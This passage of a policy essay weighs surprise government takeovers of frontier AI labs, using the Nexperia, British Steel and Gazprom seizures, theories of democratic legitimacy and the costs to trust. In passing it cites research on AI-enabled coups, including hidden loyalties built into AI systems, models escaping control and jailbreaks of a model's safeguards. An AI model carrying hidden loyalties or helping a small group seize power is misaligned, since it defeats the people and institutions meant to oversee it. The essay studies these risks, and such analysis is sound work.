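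Nexperia had to know about the order to obey it, so this secrecy wasn't needed to surprise the company. From September 30, the government was mainly keeping the order from parliament, the public and the carmakers that relied on Nexperia's chips. Officials may have wanted time for quiet talks with Beijing, or hoped to avoid alarming customers. If so, the secrecy gained them less than two weeks, which carmakers could have used to stock up on chips.

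#### The minister's order and the court's measures

Wingtech lost control of Nexperia mainly because of a separate court case. Nexperia's chief legal officer had asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears company disputes, to suspend the chief executive. The government says it did not make the decisions that followed and was not responsible for them.

| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
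|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The economy minister | Nexperia's chief legal officer |
| Legal basis | Goods Availability Act of 1952 | Dutch company law |
| What it did | Barred major changes and let the minister block or reverse decisions | Suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director and put all shares but one under an administrator |
| Is it in force? | Suspended since November 19, 2025 | Yes |

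The order was meant to stop Nexperia from moving its assets, but it was the court that removed the chief executive accused of moving them. The court's measures didn't depend on the order, so they stayed in force after Karremans suspended it.

#### China's response

By mid-October China had restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan had accounted for about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The order was intended to keep chips available in an emergency, but within weeks it had helped cause shortages at carmakers.

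In early November, after a trade deal with the United States, China told the Netherlands it would let supplies resume. Karremans suspended his order on November 19 and called this a constructive step after good talks with Beijing. Taylor Wessing thinks pressure from the car industry may also have contributed. Deliveries had partly resumed by December.

But a rift had already opened between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in February 2026 that this had happened after it imposed its measures in October 2025. It ordered an investigation into how the company had been run and kept the measures in place (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The court added that the minister's order had played no role in its decision and that the shares had not been expropriated, since they still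 belonged to Yuching.

The investigators will report to the court and the parties, but in principle not to the public. They had apparently not finished by November 2026. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech was then asking a court in Dongguan to have the investigation called off or, failing that, to give Wingtech all the shares in Nexperia for free. On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop both claims and to let the officials running Nexperia look for new investors. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

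The same officials say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. In October 2026, Nexperia had received no substantive reply to its requests for their financial data (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*). The Dongguan court has frozen $318 million of Nexperia's assets (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). The Chinese arm has found other suppliers for some of its silicon wafers and resumed work at the plant. Nexperia wants $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

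On December 1, Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reported that the split had left Nexperia without control of five Chinese subsidiaries, including important factories for the last stages of chipmaking. Much of the $1.18 billion is accounting losses, such as $448 million of written-off goodwill, and revenue for 2025 barely fell, to $2.04 billion. The company survived, but it is smaller and has to rebuild in Malaysia and the Philippines what it used to have in China.

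The court's measures and China's restrictions probably did more to split Nexperia than Karremans's order did, and nobody knows how much of the company would have stayed in Europe if he had done nothing. But the Dutch authorities ended up with less of it than they had meant to protect.

### How the three cases compare

| | Gazprom Germania | British Steel | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the owner's move to state control | 3 days after the last transfer, at most 10 after the first | 12 days after officials learned of the canceled orders | Unclear; the government cited "recent and acute signals" |
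| Warning the owner had | None known | Long negotiations and the recall of Parliament | None known |
| What was secret | The decision, for a few days | The internal options, and the bill until two hours before debate | The order, for 12 days after it took effect |
| What the legislature did | Passed the power years earlier | Passed the power in one day | Passed the power in 1952 and got an explanation afterward |
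| What the state secured | The company and its German infrastructure | Both furnaces | Operations outside China |
| What it didn't secure | Russian gas | A profitable business | Five Chinese subsidiaries |
| Cost so far | A state loan, then nationalization | At least £555 million of public money | $1.18 billion in one-off losses for the company |

The costs are not directly comparable, because Britain's is public spending and Nexperia's is mostly a fall in the value of its assets. Germany might recover much of its money by selling SEFE.

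#### Open legislation was fast enough for a steelworks

Britain took control of the site 12 days after learning of the canceled orders. Parliament used only one of those days, and officials spent much of the rest seeking money and negotiating with Jingye. A secret order ready for signature would have saved a day or two, but a quicker decision could have saved more than a week. Germany was faster because it already had a public law in place.

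This is evidence against the idea that a government must choose between openness and speed. But a British government with a large majority can pass a bill in a day much more easily than an American president can get one through Congress. The government also had more time with the furnaces, since they couldn't be moved and their stocks took weeks to run down. With model weights, even one day's notice would be too long if the lab was determined to act first.

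#### Control of a company stopped at the border

A Dutch court could take away Wingtech's votes in Nexperia, a Dutch company, but it couldn't make managers in Dongguan obey the new director. The minister's order formally covered every Nexperia office worldwide, but it worked only where people had some reason to fear Dutch law, and people in China had better reasons to side with Wingtech.

An AI lab with a foreign affiliate could split the way Nexperia did. American officials might take over the headquarters, then find the old managers running the same model from a data center overseas. The affiliate would be in a stronger position than Nexperia's Chinese arm, which had to look for new wafers after the split. With a complete copy of the weights, it would need only computers and a few engineers. Much would depend on the host government. An ally might close the data center and hand it over to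 the Americans, which China had no reason to do for the Netherlands.

The Dutch case also shows that the strongest response to a takeover may come from another government. Officials preparing to surprise a lab would have to consider how foreign owners, customers and suppliers might retaliate. Consulting other governments beforehand would help, but more people would then know about the plan.

#### All three governments reacted to something

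Each government could point to something the owner had already done, such as an unapproved transfer, a canceled shipment or a suspicious order for wafers. This made the takeovers easier to justify in public and in court. A government that seized AI labs before any of them had tried to move or publish weights would have no such evidence and would have to rely on a prediction. But if it waited for evidence, a copy of the weights might be abroad by the time it acted.

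When owners act slowly, waiting can work well if officials are monitoring them. The British government received regular reports on raw materials, and German law required notice of share transfers. Neither depended on secrecy, and both gave officials the timely warning they most needed. A lab's asset sales or share transfers would be visible in much the same way.

The owners' motives make these cases weaker evidence for premise 1, that labs would act first if warned of a takeover. Jingye was openly closing a business that lost money. The Dutch court found indications that Nexperia's chief executive had changed strategy under the threat of upcoming American sanctions. Gazprom may have feared losing its German subsidiary, but nobody has established why it chose such a strange way of giving it up. The governments wanted to stop what the three owners were doing, but that doesn't mean the owners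 were trying to escape a seizure.

#### Control came before ownership

All three governments began with measures that worked somewhat like freeze orders, without taking the shares. Germany nationalized SEFE seven months after it appointed a trustee, and Britain took ownership of British Steel 15 months after it entered the site. In the Netherlands, Yuching still owns the shares, although the officials running Nexperia are now asking whether other investors would buy a stake.

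A government could take the first step by surprise and then debate a merger of AI labs in the open, as Britain debated the nationalization. But as with British Steel, a temporary arrangement can become expensive when nobody has planned what comes next. Keeping a frontier lab training models would take far more money than keeping a steelworks running, and the lab's researchers could leave if they grew tired of waiting.

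#### Why three cases can't give a success rate

These three cases don't show how often governments act in time. All three governments did, more or less, but the cases are well known because the governments intervened. If an owner moves everything abroad before officials notice, there may be no takeover to study. Other governments have heard an alarming rumor, done nothing and turned out to be right. A success rate would have to count both kinds of case, and nobody has a list of them.

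Each government also had only one company to deal with, while a forced consolidation would involve several labs at once.

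## Whether a surprise takeover can be democratically legitimate

The three European governments relied on laws that anyone could read, though Britain's was only hours old when officials entered the steelworks. A secretly planned merger of AI labs might rely on a legal theory that nobody outside the executive had heard of. Many people would call such a merger illegitimate even if it went smoothly and kept every copy of the weights in the country. They would mean that the government had no right to do it, which is different from saying that it was illegal or unpopular.

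Their objection runs as follows:

1. Citizens must be able to judge major uses of state power.
2. Secret planning keeps them from judging a takeover until nobody can reverse it.
3. A surprise takeover is therefore illegitimate.

The earlier worked example scored lost legitimacy in points and compared it with the harm that surprise prevents. Someone who accepts this objection might refuse to compare the two at all, because efficiency doesn't give a government the right to seize companies.

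### What citizens need to judge, and when

Few people deny that citizens should be able to judge what their government does. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that elections can't work as oversight unless citizens at least have a right to information. But voters judge most government decisions afterward, if at all. They can debate the law on police searches beforehand, for example, but can judge each search only once it is over. Requiring citizens to judge every major act beforehand would rule out too much. A more plausible requirement is that they be able to judge either the rule in advance or the act while they can still do something about it.

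How long the public could still reverse a surprise takeover depends on what officials do next. The government can dismiss an administrator, lift a freeze or return shares months later, but it can't make researchers forget what they learned from a rival's code or divide up a model that several labs trained together. The public would have a real choice for the first 60 days if officials kept the labs apart during that time, but not if they pooled everything on the first morning. An openly debated merger would be just as hard to undo, but citizens would have had their say before it happened.

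Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else can make a takeover legitimate. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches the problem through what philosophers call the content-independence of political authority, which means that people have reason to obey a legitimate order because of who issued it, whatever it tells them to do. A secret order might therefore have authority if the right body issued it in the right way, but citizens would still need a way to find out whether that had happened.

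### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political secrecy in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the person is acting on, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test is hypothetical, so officials don't have to publish anything, but their rule must be able to survive publication. Passing the test doesn't prove that an action is right.

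Kant gives the example of a large state that wants to absorb a small one that breaks up its territory. The large state can't announce the rule that it may do this, because small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the same territory. Kant took that as a sign that the rule was unjust. In a surprise takeover, the rule "Take over the labs before they can protect themselves" seems to fail for the same reason.

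But a police operation against the mafia also fails Kant's publicity test, since the gangsters would hide if they knew the date. The encyclopedia uses this case to show how much the result depends on the wording of the rule. The police can't publish the rule "raid the mafia on Tuesday", but they can publish "raid criminal gangs on dates we don't announce". Kant never settled how specific the rule should be, and an official who words it vaguely enough can get almost any secret plan through the test.

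As a repair, the philosopher David Luban suggested that if publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only when whatever defeats it is at least partly justified. Publicity might let gangsters escape the police, for example, but they have no good reason to escape. With AI labs, the need for secrecy counts heavily against a takeover if officials fear that a judge would find it unlawful or Congress would vote it down, but only a little if they fear that an executive would smuggle weights abroad to protect an investment. Researchers who would publish a model because they sincerely feared a government monopoly are a harder case, and people's views of them will probably depend on who they think should control AI.

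Kant's test can also be too easy to pass. He accepted that a ruler with irresistible power can announce a harsh rule without defeating its purpose. A government that already controlled every large data center could give the labs a month's notice of a takeover and pass the test, however bad its reasons.

Some philosophers have defended secrecy much more strongly. In 1874 the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that an action might be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Officials who planned a takeover while denying that any plan existed would need an argument like Sidgwick's, but nobody outside the group could tell them if they were applying it badly.

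### Thompson on debating the secrecy itself

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) points out that some policies citizens would want can work only if officials hide the details, but that citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see. He argues that a government may keep a policy secret if the public can debate the decision to keep it secret. People can discuss whether police should use unmarked cars, for example, without learning which cars are unmarked.

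Congress could hold public hearings on whether the government should have secret plans to take over AI labs at all. It could also debate which emergencies the plans may cover, how long they may stay secret and who outside the executive branch has to see them. American presidents' pre-drafted emergency orders haven't had this kind of scrutiny, because the public knows they exist but has never had much chance to debate whether Congress should see them.

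The best objection to Thompson's approach is that agreeing to secrecy in general gives people little control over any particular secret. Voters might approve secret plans for "AI emergencies" while imagining a model that had escaped human control, and officials might then write a plan to take over a lab that had annoyed the president. Besides public debate, the approach therefore needs an institution independent of those officials to read the plan and check that it fits what the public agreed to.

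Labs would also learn from the debate that a takeover was possible, though not when it would happen. A lab that had never considered a takeover might start hedging against one after watching the hearings. A government can't avoid this drawback by holding the debate in private.

### Gross on breaking the law and admitting it

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argues that when no law allows what officials think they have to do to protect the public, they may break the law as long as they openly admit it. The people, or their representatives, then decide whether to approve the action or hold the officials responsible. Because officials can't know how that decision will go, they should hesitate before acting. Gross thinks this can protect the law better than the usual practice of stretching it to fit each emergency, which sets precedents.

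Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861, when he took military measures without authority at the start of the Civil War and told Congress that he trusted it to ratify them. A president who seized AI labs would likewise have to say on the first day that no statute permitted the seizure, and ask Congress to approve or undo it. Most government lawyers would advise against saying that. Relying on a strained reading of the Defense Production Act instead wouldn't meet Gross's condition, and neither would keeping quiet for 12 days, as the Dutch government did about its order to Nexperia.

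Congress might also fail to answer. Truman told it about the steel seizure the next morning and again 12 days later, and it neither approved the seizure nor ended it. This wasn't a true case of Gross's model, because Truman claimed that the Constitution allowed the seizure. But it suggests that a government following the model should say in advance what will happen if Congress doesn't act. For AI labs, the safer rule would be that the takeover ends unless Congress votes to keep it.

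Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, raised the most serious objection to Gross. He argued that once officials treat lawbreaking as a virtue, they may feed the public's panic so they can keep breaking the law. Congress also wouldn't be deciding freely, because by the time it voted, returning the weights to labs that feared a second takeover might be more dangerous than keeping them. Many members who would never have authorized the takeover might approve it for that reason.

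### Ackerman on powers that lapse

Ackerman's own 2004 proposal, designed for terrorist attacks, lets the executive act first but makes an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The table applies his schedule to the U.S. Congress, assuming that every member votes.

| Period | Support needed | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if Congress is away | None | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 218 | 51 |
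| Two months after that | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every further two months | 80% | 348 | 80 |

From about the seventh month, 21 senators could end the emergency. Opposition members would also hold most seats on the oversight committees and have immediate access to all the government's documents. Ackerman wanted the required majority to rise over time partly because a ruling party can use an emergency to win elections, which is harder if it needs the other party's votes to extend the emergency.

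These limits are much stricter than any in the earlier cases. Britain controlled the Scunthorpe steelworks for 15 months before nationalizing it, and the American railroads stayed under federal control for 26 months. Under Ackerman's schedule, both takeovers would have needed 80% support for more than half that time.

Tribe and Gudridge replied to Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004) and were wary of talk about leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. For AI labs, the more practical worry is that his proposal depends on being able to undo emergency measures. Detainees go home when the power to hold them lapses, but merged labs' research would stay pooled after the power over them lapsed. The companies would also have a great deal of money and would need to persuade only 21 senators to block renewal, so lobbying might end a takeover that was still necessary.

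Ackerman relied on the judgment that a terrorist attack, however terrible, wouldn't destroy the government. A model that had escaped control might destroy it, which would be a reason to give officials more time than he allowed. But he wanted limits because leaders might use a panic to gain permanent power, and leaders who had just acquired every frontier lab would be unusually well placed to do so. His schedule would probably work best for a freeze or for temporary management, if officials also had to keep the labs' research separate until the later votes.

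### Posner and Vermeule on leaving it to the executive

Posner and Vermeule's 2009 paper *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* argues that legislatures hand over power in a crisis because they have no realistic alternative. It compares the attacks of September 11, 2001 with the financial crisis of 2008. In both, the public demanded quick action, and nobody understood the situation well. Legislators knew they didn't understand it either, and they gave the executive large new powers and hoped for the best.

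Posner and Vermeule's reasoning fits an AI emergency quite well, since Congress would probably have to take the executive's word about a classified test. They have argued elsewhere that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than the law does. On this view, a president who seized the labs for a bad reason would suffer politically.

But neither of their cases needed much secrecy. Congress authorized military force a week after the 2001 attacks. In 2008 the Treasury openly asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House rejected the plan on September 29, the stock market fell sharply, and Congress then passed a version with more oversight. In each case the executive got most, but not all, of what it wanted, and legislators had at least some chance to change the terms. Both cases are better evidence for asking Congress quickly than for bypassing it.

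The argument is also mostly about what legislatures do, and a legislature can be wrong to give in to pressure. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes, quoted in NYU School of Law's magazine, thought that escaping the usual checks after 2001 gave the Bush administration the flexibility "to shoot first and aim afterward". If officials take over the wrong lab or respond to a faulty test, speed won't fix the mistake. Judges have also become less deferential. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts may not accept an agency's reading of a law just because the law is ambiguous.

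Posner and Vermeule show that the executive's freedom to act depends heavily on its credibility. George W. Bush claimed far more power in 2001 than in 2008, and they explain the difference mainly by the support and trust he had lost in between. A president whom half the country already distrusts might therefore have the least room to act alone, even in a real emergency.

### Scarry on rehearsed consent

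Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, rejects the idea that emergencies leave no time for democracy. "Thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible," she writes in *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*. She proposes that people do the thinking in advance and in public, then practice until they can act quickly together.

*Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig 2014) describes the examples in Scarry's book *Thinking in an Emergency*. People who have learned CPR don't freeze or look for an expert when a stranger's heart stops. Communities in Saskatchewan sign contracts to help each other in floods and fires, and hold yearly exercises so that everyone knows what to bring. Switzerland supports bomb shelters for all its inhabitants. *The Christian Century* describes a fourth example from the book, the American Constitution's limits on going to war.

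Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, recalls two nurses preparing to give his comatose daughter a blood transfusion. They read her name and blood type aloud from the file and the bag, then swapped the two and read them again. In Daily News Egypt's *Rules for Calamity and Crisis*, he writes that professionals follow such scripts because people in a crisis make predictable but avoidable mistakes. Two officials could use the same method to check an order to lock a lab's accounts, and it would take a minute.

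Scarry also thinks that secret plans often need more cooperation than the planners realize. American emergency plans give important officials special badges so that other drivers will let them through traffic jams, but nobody has told the public about them, so drivers may not move. A surprise takeover would have the same weakness. If a stranger phoned an engineer at a data center and demanded the encryption keys, the engineer would have good reason to refuse and call the boss. An engineer who had practiced the procedure would know how to check that the order was real.

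Rehearsing a takeover is riskier than rehearsing a flood response because the labs would take part and learn, for example, which accounts officials meant to lock first. Scarry's examples involve people who want the same outcome, but some participants in a forced consolidation would be trying to prevent it. Honig contrasts Scarry's approach with the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, which nobody expected and the government largely ignored. Activists had to force officials to respond and had no rehearsed procedure for doing so. An AI emergency could be just as unfamiliar.

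Rehearsal would still help with steps that labs can't easily use against the government. Officials and cloud companies could practice verifying an order's signature, keeping services running for hospitals and other customers, and telling employees their rights.

### Three plans with the same actions

Suppose that one morning officials freeze the weights of four AI labs, put an administrator in charge of each, and announce that all four will join under one public body. They act the same way in each of three versions. In the first, only the president and a small group of officials knew of the plan. In the second, the leaders of both parties in Congress had also seen it in a closed session. In the third, Congress had passed a public statute years earlier that allowed such a takeover under stated conditions, and officials kept only the date secret.

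| | Executive only | Leaders of both parties knew | Published statute, secret date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, with Luban's repair | Wrong if officials are hiding from courts or Congress | Wrong for the same reason | Passes the test |
| Thompson | Illegitimate | Legitimate if the public had debated such briefings | Legitimate |
| Gross | Acceptable if officials admit it and the public approves | The same | Lawful, so nothing to forgive |
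| Ackerman | Illegitimate without an emergency law; with one, good for a week or two | The same, since a briefing isn't a vote | Legitimate if it lapses without growing majorities |
| Posner and Vermeule | Acceptable in a real emergency | Acceptable and more credible | Acceptable, but might tie the president's hands |
| Scarry | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Legitimate if people had practiced it |

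These verdicts are inferences, since none of these writers was discussing AI labs. All of them could accept the takeover under the published statute, at least with conditions. Only Posner and Vermeule would readily accept the version known to the executive alone. Gross would accept it only after a confession and a vote that could reject it.

Showing the plan to congressional leaders would give it only limited legitimacy. The leaders could ask questions, demand changes or threaten to cut off money. But they couldn't tell their voters, and perhaps not even their own staff, as happened with the atomic bomb. They also wouldn't have to defend their reasons in public. The political theorist Jon Elster says that people who argue in front of an audience have to appeal to the common good even if they don't care about it, an effect he calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". In private, a leader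 could agree to the plan in exchange for a data center in their home state.

The briefing would be more useful if a president meant to use the merged lab against the other party, because that party's leaders would be among the likely victims and would have a strong reason to object or leak the plan. They would be less likely to protect people both parties disliked.

Officials would do the same things on Tuesday morning in all three versions, but the labs would be better prepared under the published statute. They would have known for years that a takeover was possible, and some might have taken precautions. The statute would therefore make the takeover more legitimate but less of a surprise. Under several of the theories, though, officials shouldn't act at all without that added legitimacy.

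### When the planners end up running the lab

Seizing all the frontier labs, unlike seizing a steelworks, may make a government much harder to remove. The people who planned the takeover would know where everything was, would probably have chosen the administrators, and could easily end up controlling the merged lab.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He warned that too few people could check whether the system was safe, and that a small group could gain enormous power before outsiders knew enough to object. Both worries apply to labs that officials merge by surprise, especially if they keep the work secret afterward.

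Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and civil servants. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing those people's jobs. They described three ways this might happen. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems, which would survive as the systems spread through the government and the army. Or a small group could have sole access to AI abilities that help in seizing power, such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

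Forced consolidation would make sole access more likely because, as Hadshar and Davidson warned, a single project removes the rivals with the skill and motive to expose malpractice. Secret planning adds to this risk, since officials who want to prevent leaks will choose a small, loyal group, which is also less likely to report an abuse. As an invented example, suppose that each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing a power grab and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one would speak up is about 87% with 200 people and about 18% with 20. The choices that keep a plan secret from the labs therefore also shield the planners from scrutiny by everyone else.

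Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that the first project to build AGI might gain enough of an advantage over everyone else to become a de facto world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with far more force and can step in. A government-led project has no government above it to do the same. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war or cutting off the parts it needs to make chips, but its own citizens couldn't comfortably depend on either.

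This is speculative, and Forethought says it has only weak confidence in the implications it draws. But an advantage much smaller than what ruling the world would take would still matter. A president's staff could do serious damage if they alone had the country's best hacking and persuasion tools a few months before an election.

In an emergency, the Roman Senate could ask the consuls, who were the Republic's chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator for up to six months, but the consul making the appointment couldn't choose himself. About ninety dictators served over three hundred years, and none overstayed the limit. A takeover law could likewise bar everyone who planned or ordered the takeover from running the merged lab, and could give control of the models to people the president couldn't dismiss. The Roman rule eventually failed when Sulla and Caesar, each backed by an army, held the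 title without the six-month limit. A rule about who may run a lab might fail too once the lab's models could help someone ignore it.

The danger also changes how the theories apply. Gross relies on the public being able to punish officials after the takeover, and Posner and Vermeule rely on the next election, but by then the planners would already have the models. Thompson's public debate, Scarry's rehearsals, and any rule about who may run the merged lab all come before the takeover.

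### The labs haven't asked the public either

Supporters of a surprise takeover can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the labs also make decisions in private that could affect everyone. Citizens don't choose a lab's chief executive or approve its next training run. If secret decisions about powerful AI are illegitimate, so is the present arrangement.

Forethought supports part of this reply. It argues that corporate governance wasn't designed to handle political power and hasn't been tested at it. A chief executive with a sufficiently advanced AI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would lie with the company's largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Forethought thinks elected governments have much more right to use political power, so the possibility of a de facto world government makes a government-led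 project more desirable.

But that is an argument for public control of AI, which a government could establish through an open law. It doesn't justify officials planning the takeover in secret. Forethought itself wants several democratic countries to share control, under an agreement that they would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. It also warns that if a private lab develops advanced AI first, the government will probably intervene anyway and hastily set up a project without other countries. A surprise takeover by one government would have much the same faults.

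The comparison between labs and governments leaves out how each can treat people who object. A lab can't arrest its critics or order a court to stand aside, and for now competitors, regulators and journalists are watching it. Some of those checks are weak, and a lab with a far better model might escape them. The reply does show that both supporters and critics of surprise should measure lost legitimacy against the present, when a few companies already decide a great deal, rather than against an ideal democracy. By that measure, a takeover under a public statute could be more legitimate than leaving the labs alone, but one known only to the president's staff would replace several unelected groups with one that also controlled the police.

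## What surprise costs in trust

Even if a court upheld a surprise takeover and Congress ratified it, the engineers who understand the models might answer officials' questions as briefly as the law allowed. The takeover would be legitimate, but the government would have lost trust, meaning people's willingness to share information and cooperate without being compelled.

Trust can also survive an act that people consider illegitimate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the June 12 order hadn't followed a transparent and fair legal process. Less than three weeks later, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the same government earlier access to Anthropic's models.

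### Who would have to cooperate

Officials can order a lab's managers to hand over passwords, but they can't order them to mention a problem that officials don't know to ask about, such as a safety test that gives unreliable results or a training run that failed for reasons nobody wrote down. When the government seized the railroads in 1917 and the steel mills in 1952, it relied on the existing managers, and a merged lab would probably have to do the same. If those managers discovered that officials had planned the takeover while holding friendly meetings with them about safety, they would have good reason to say little at the next meeting.

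A merged lab would need even more from its technical staff. Researchers from several companies would have to explain their code and their failed experiments to people who had been their rivals a week earlier. They could quietly refuse by being slow or vague, and most could find other work.

The state could pay for the merged lab itself, so it would need less goodwill from the old shareholders. But it would still depend on investors in the companies that build data centers and power plants, and they might demand guarantees after seeing the government take over a lab without notice. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the June order came. Investors then had to consider that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again. The company's latest valuation was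 $965 billion, so if that worry lowered it by even 1%, the owners would lose almost $10 billion.

Foreign governments control things that an American lab can't easily replace, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make its chips. They also have information about AI projects in their regions that Washington would want. The June order covered citizens of allied countries as well as those of rivals. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that this conflicted with a program Trump had created a year earlier to sell American AI to allies.

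Allies probably wouldn't retaliate as China did over Nexperia, but they could buy AI elsewhere. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said in August that the administration's changing demands were "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives", according to Fortune (2026). The Cairo Review similarly argues that each increase in Washington's leverage over the labs makes open-source models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive.

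### How a takeover plan could cut off information

Much of what the U.S. government knows about unreleased models comes from labs that agreed to share it. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the Commerce Department's testing center early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part. Secret planning could damage this arrangement in five steps:

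1. Testers learn what a model can do and, along the way, something about how the lab stores and protects it.
2. Officials planning a takeover need the same facts to decide when to act and where to go.
3. A lab that suspects such a plan can't tell a safety question from a planning question.
4. The lab gives officials what the law requires and volunteers less.
5. Officials then know less about the models, so they are more likely to act too late or to take over a lab that poses no danger.

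A lab has reason to volunteer a fact if

b > p × d × L

Here b is what the lab gains by sharing a fact, such as a quicker release, and p is the chance that the government will attempt a takeover. L is what the owners would lose if the takeover succeeded, and d is how much sharing the fact raises the chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials ask a lab for a list of every place it keeps its weights. Sharing the list is worth 2 units to the lab, the owners would lose 40 units in a takeover, and the list would raise the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds by 50 percentage points. If the lab thinks an attempt is 5% likely, the expected loss from sharing is 1 unit, so it shares. At 15%, the expected loss is 3 units, so it withholds the list. The threshold is 10%, where the expected loss equals the benefit of sharing.

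If a lab shared a test result showing that its model was close to a dangerous threshold, officials would be more likely to attempt a forced consolidation. Labs would therefore have the most reason to hide the results that officials most need to decide when to act.

If labs suspect a secret takeover plan and share less, the government can lose more from the missing information than it gains from surprise. Suppose that officials recognize 90% of the models that would justify a takeover when labs help fully, but only 60% when labs share the legal minimum. Suppose also that a surprise takeover secures the weights 90% of the time and an announced one 70%. A government that announces its plan then succeeds in 63% of the cases that would justify a takeover (0.9 × 0.7), while one that keeps its plan secret but is suspected succeeds in 54% (0.6 × 0.9). If no lab suspects anything, they all keep helping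 fully, and the secretive government succeeds in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In this example, the value of surprise depends on whether the labs suspect a plan, which they could do without a leak.

Officials could try to avoid the problem with a law that forces labs to hand over documents, test scores and even weights. Such a law would work much less well for an engineer's hunch that a model is behaving oddly, which nobody has a duty to write down. A lab that said less because it feared a takeover could also make one more likely. The Cairo Review warned that learning of a training run too late could push Washington toward tighter control.

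After a successful consolidation, the government would have the labs' records, so it would no longer need them to volunteer anything. The loss of trust would then affect its dealings with companies it hadn't taken over, such as cloud providers and new start-ups. Lost trust would also matter if a court gave the labs back, because officials would again depend on companies they had just tried to seize.

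### What the Fable 5 restriction did to trust

The June order is the closest thing to a test of this mechanism, and it left both sides feeling deceived. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9, and that nobody had objected. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Administration officials replied that the company had failed to honor the new executive order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the executive order's first test.

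Officials and Anthropic had already quarreled about Mythos, the more powerful version of the model. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls because Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organization that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

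After Amazon and at least five other companies raised concerns about the models' safeguards, government officials and Anthropic disagreed even about their phone calls. The officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed them off and had said its chief executive was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

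Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited fears that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global reported.

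The government lost trust too. "They screwed us," one official told Axios, and another told Fox Business that the dealings had created a lack of trust. Officials who feel misled by a lab may become more willing to act without warning it, though much of the writing on surprise takeovers focuses on how labs lose trust in officials.

Anthropic promised to tell the government more after June, whereas the disclosure mechanism alone would have led it to tell less. The company offered expanded access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), advance copies of its threat reports, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. OpenAI also gave officials a preview of GPT-5.6 and, at their request, limited the first release on June 26 to a small group of partners. The administration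 cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

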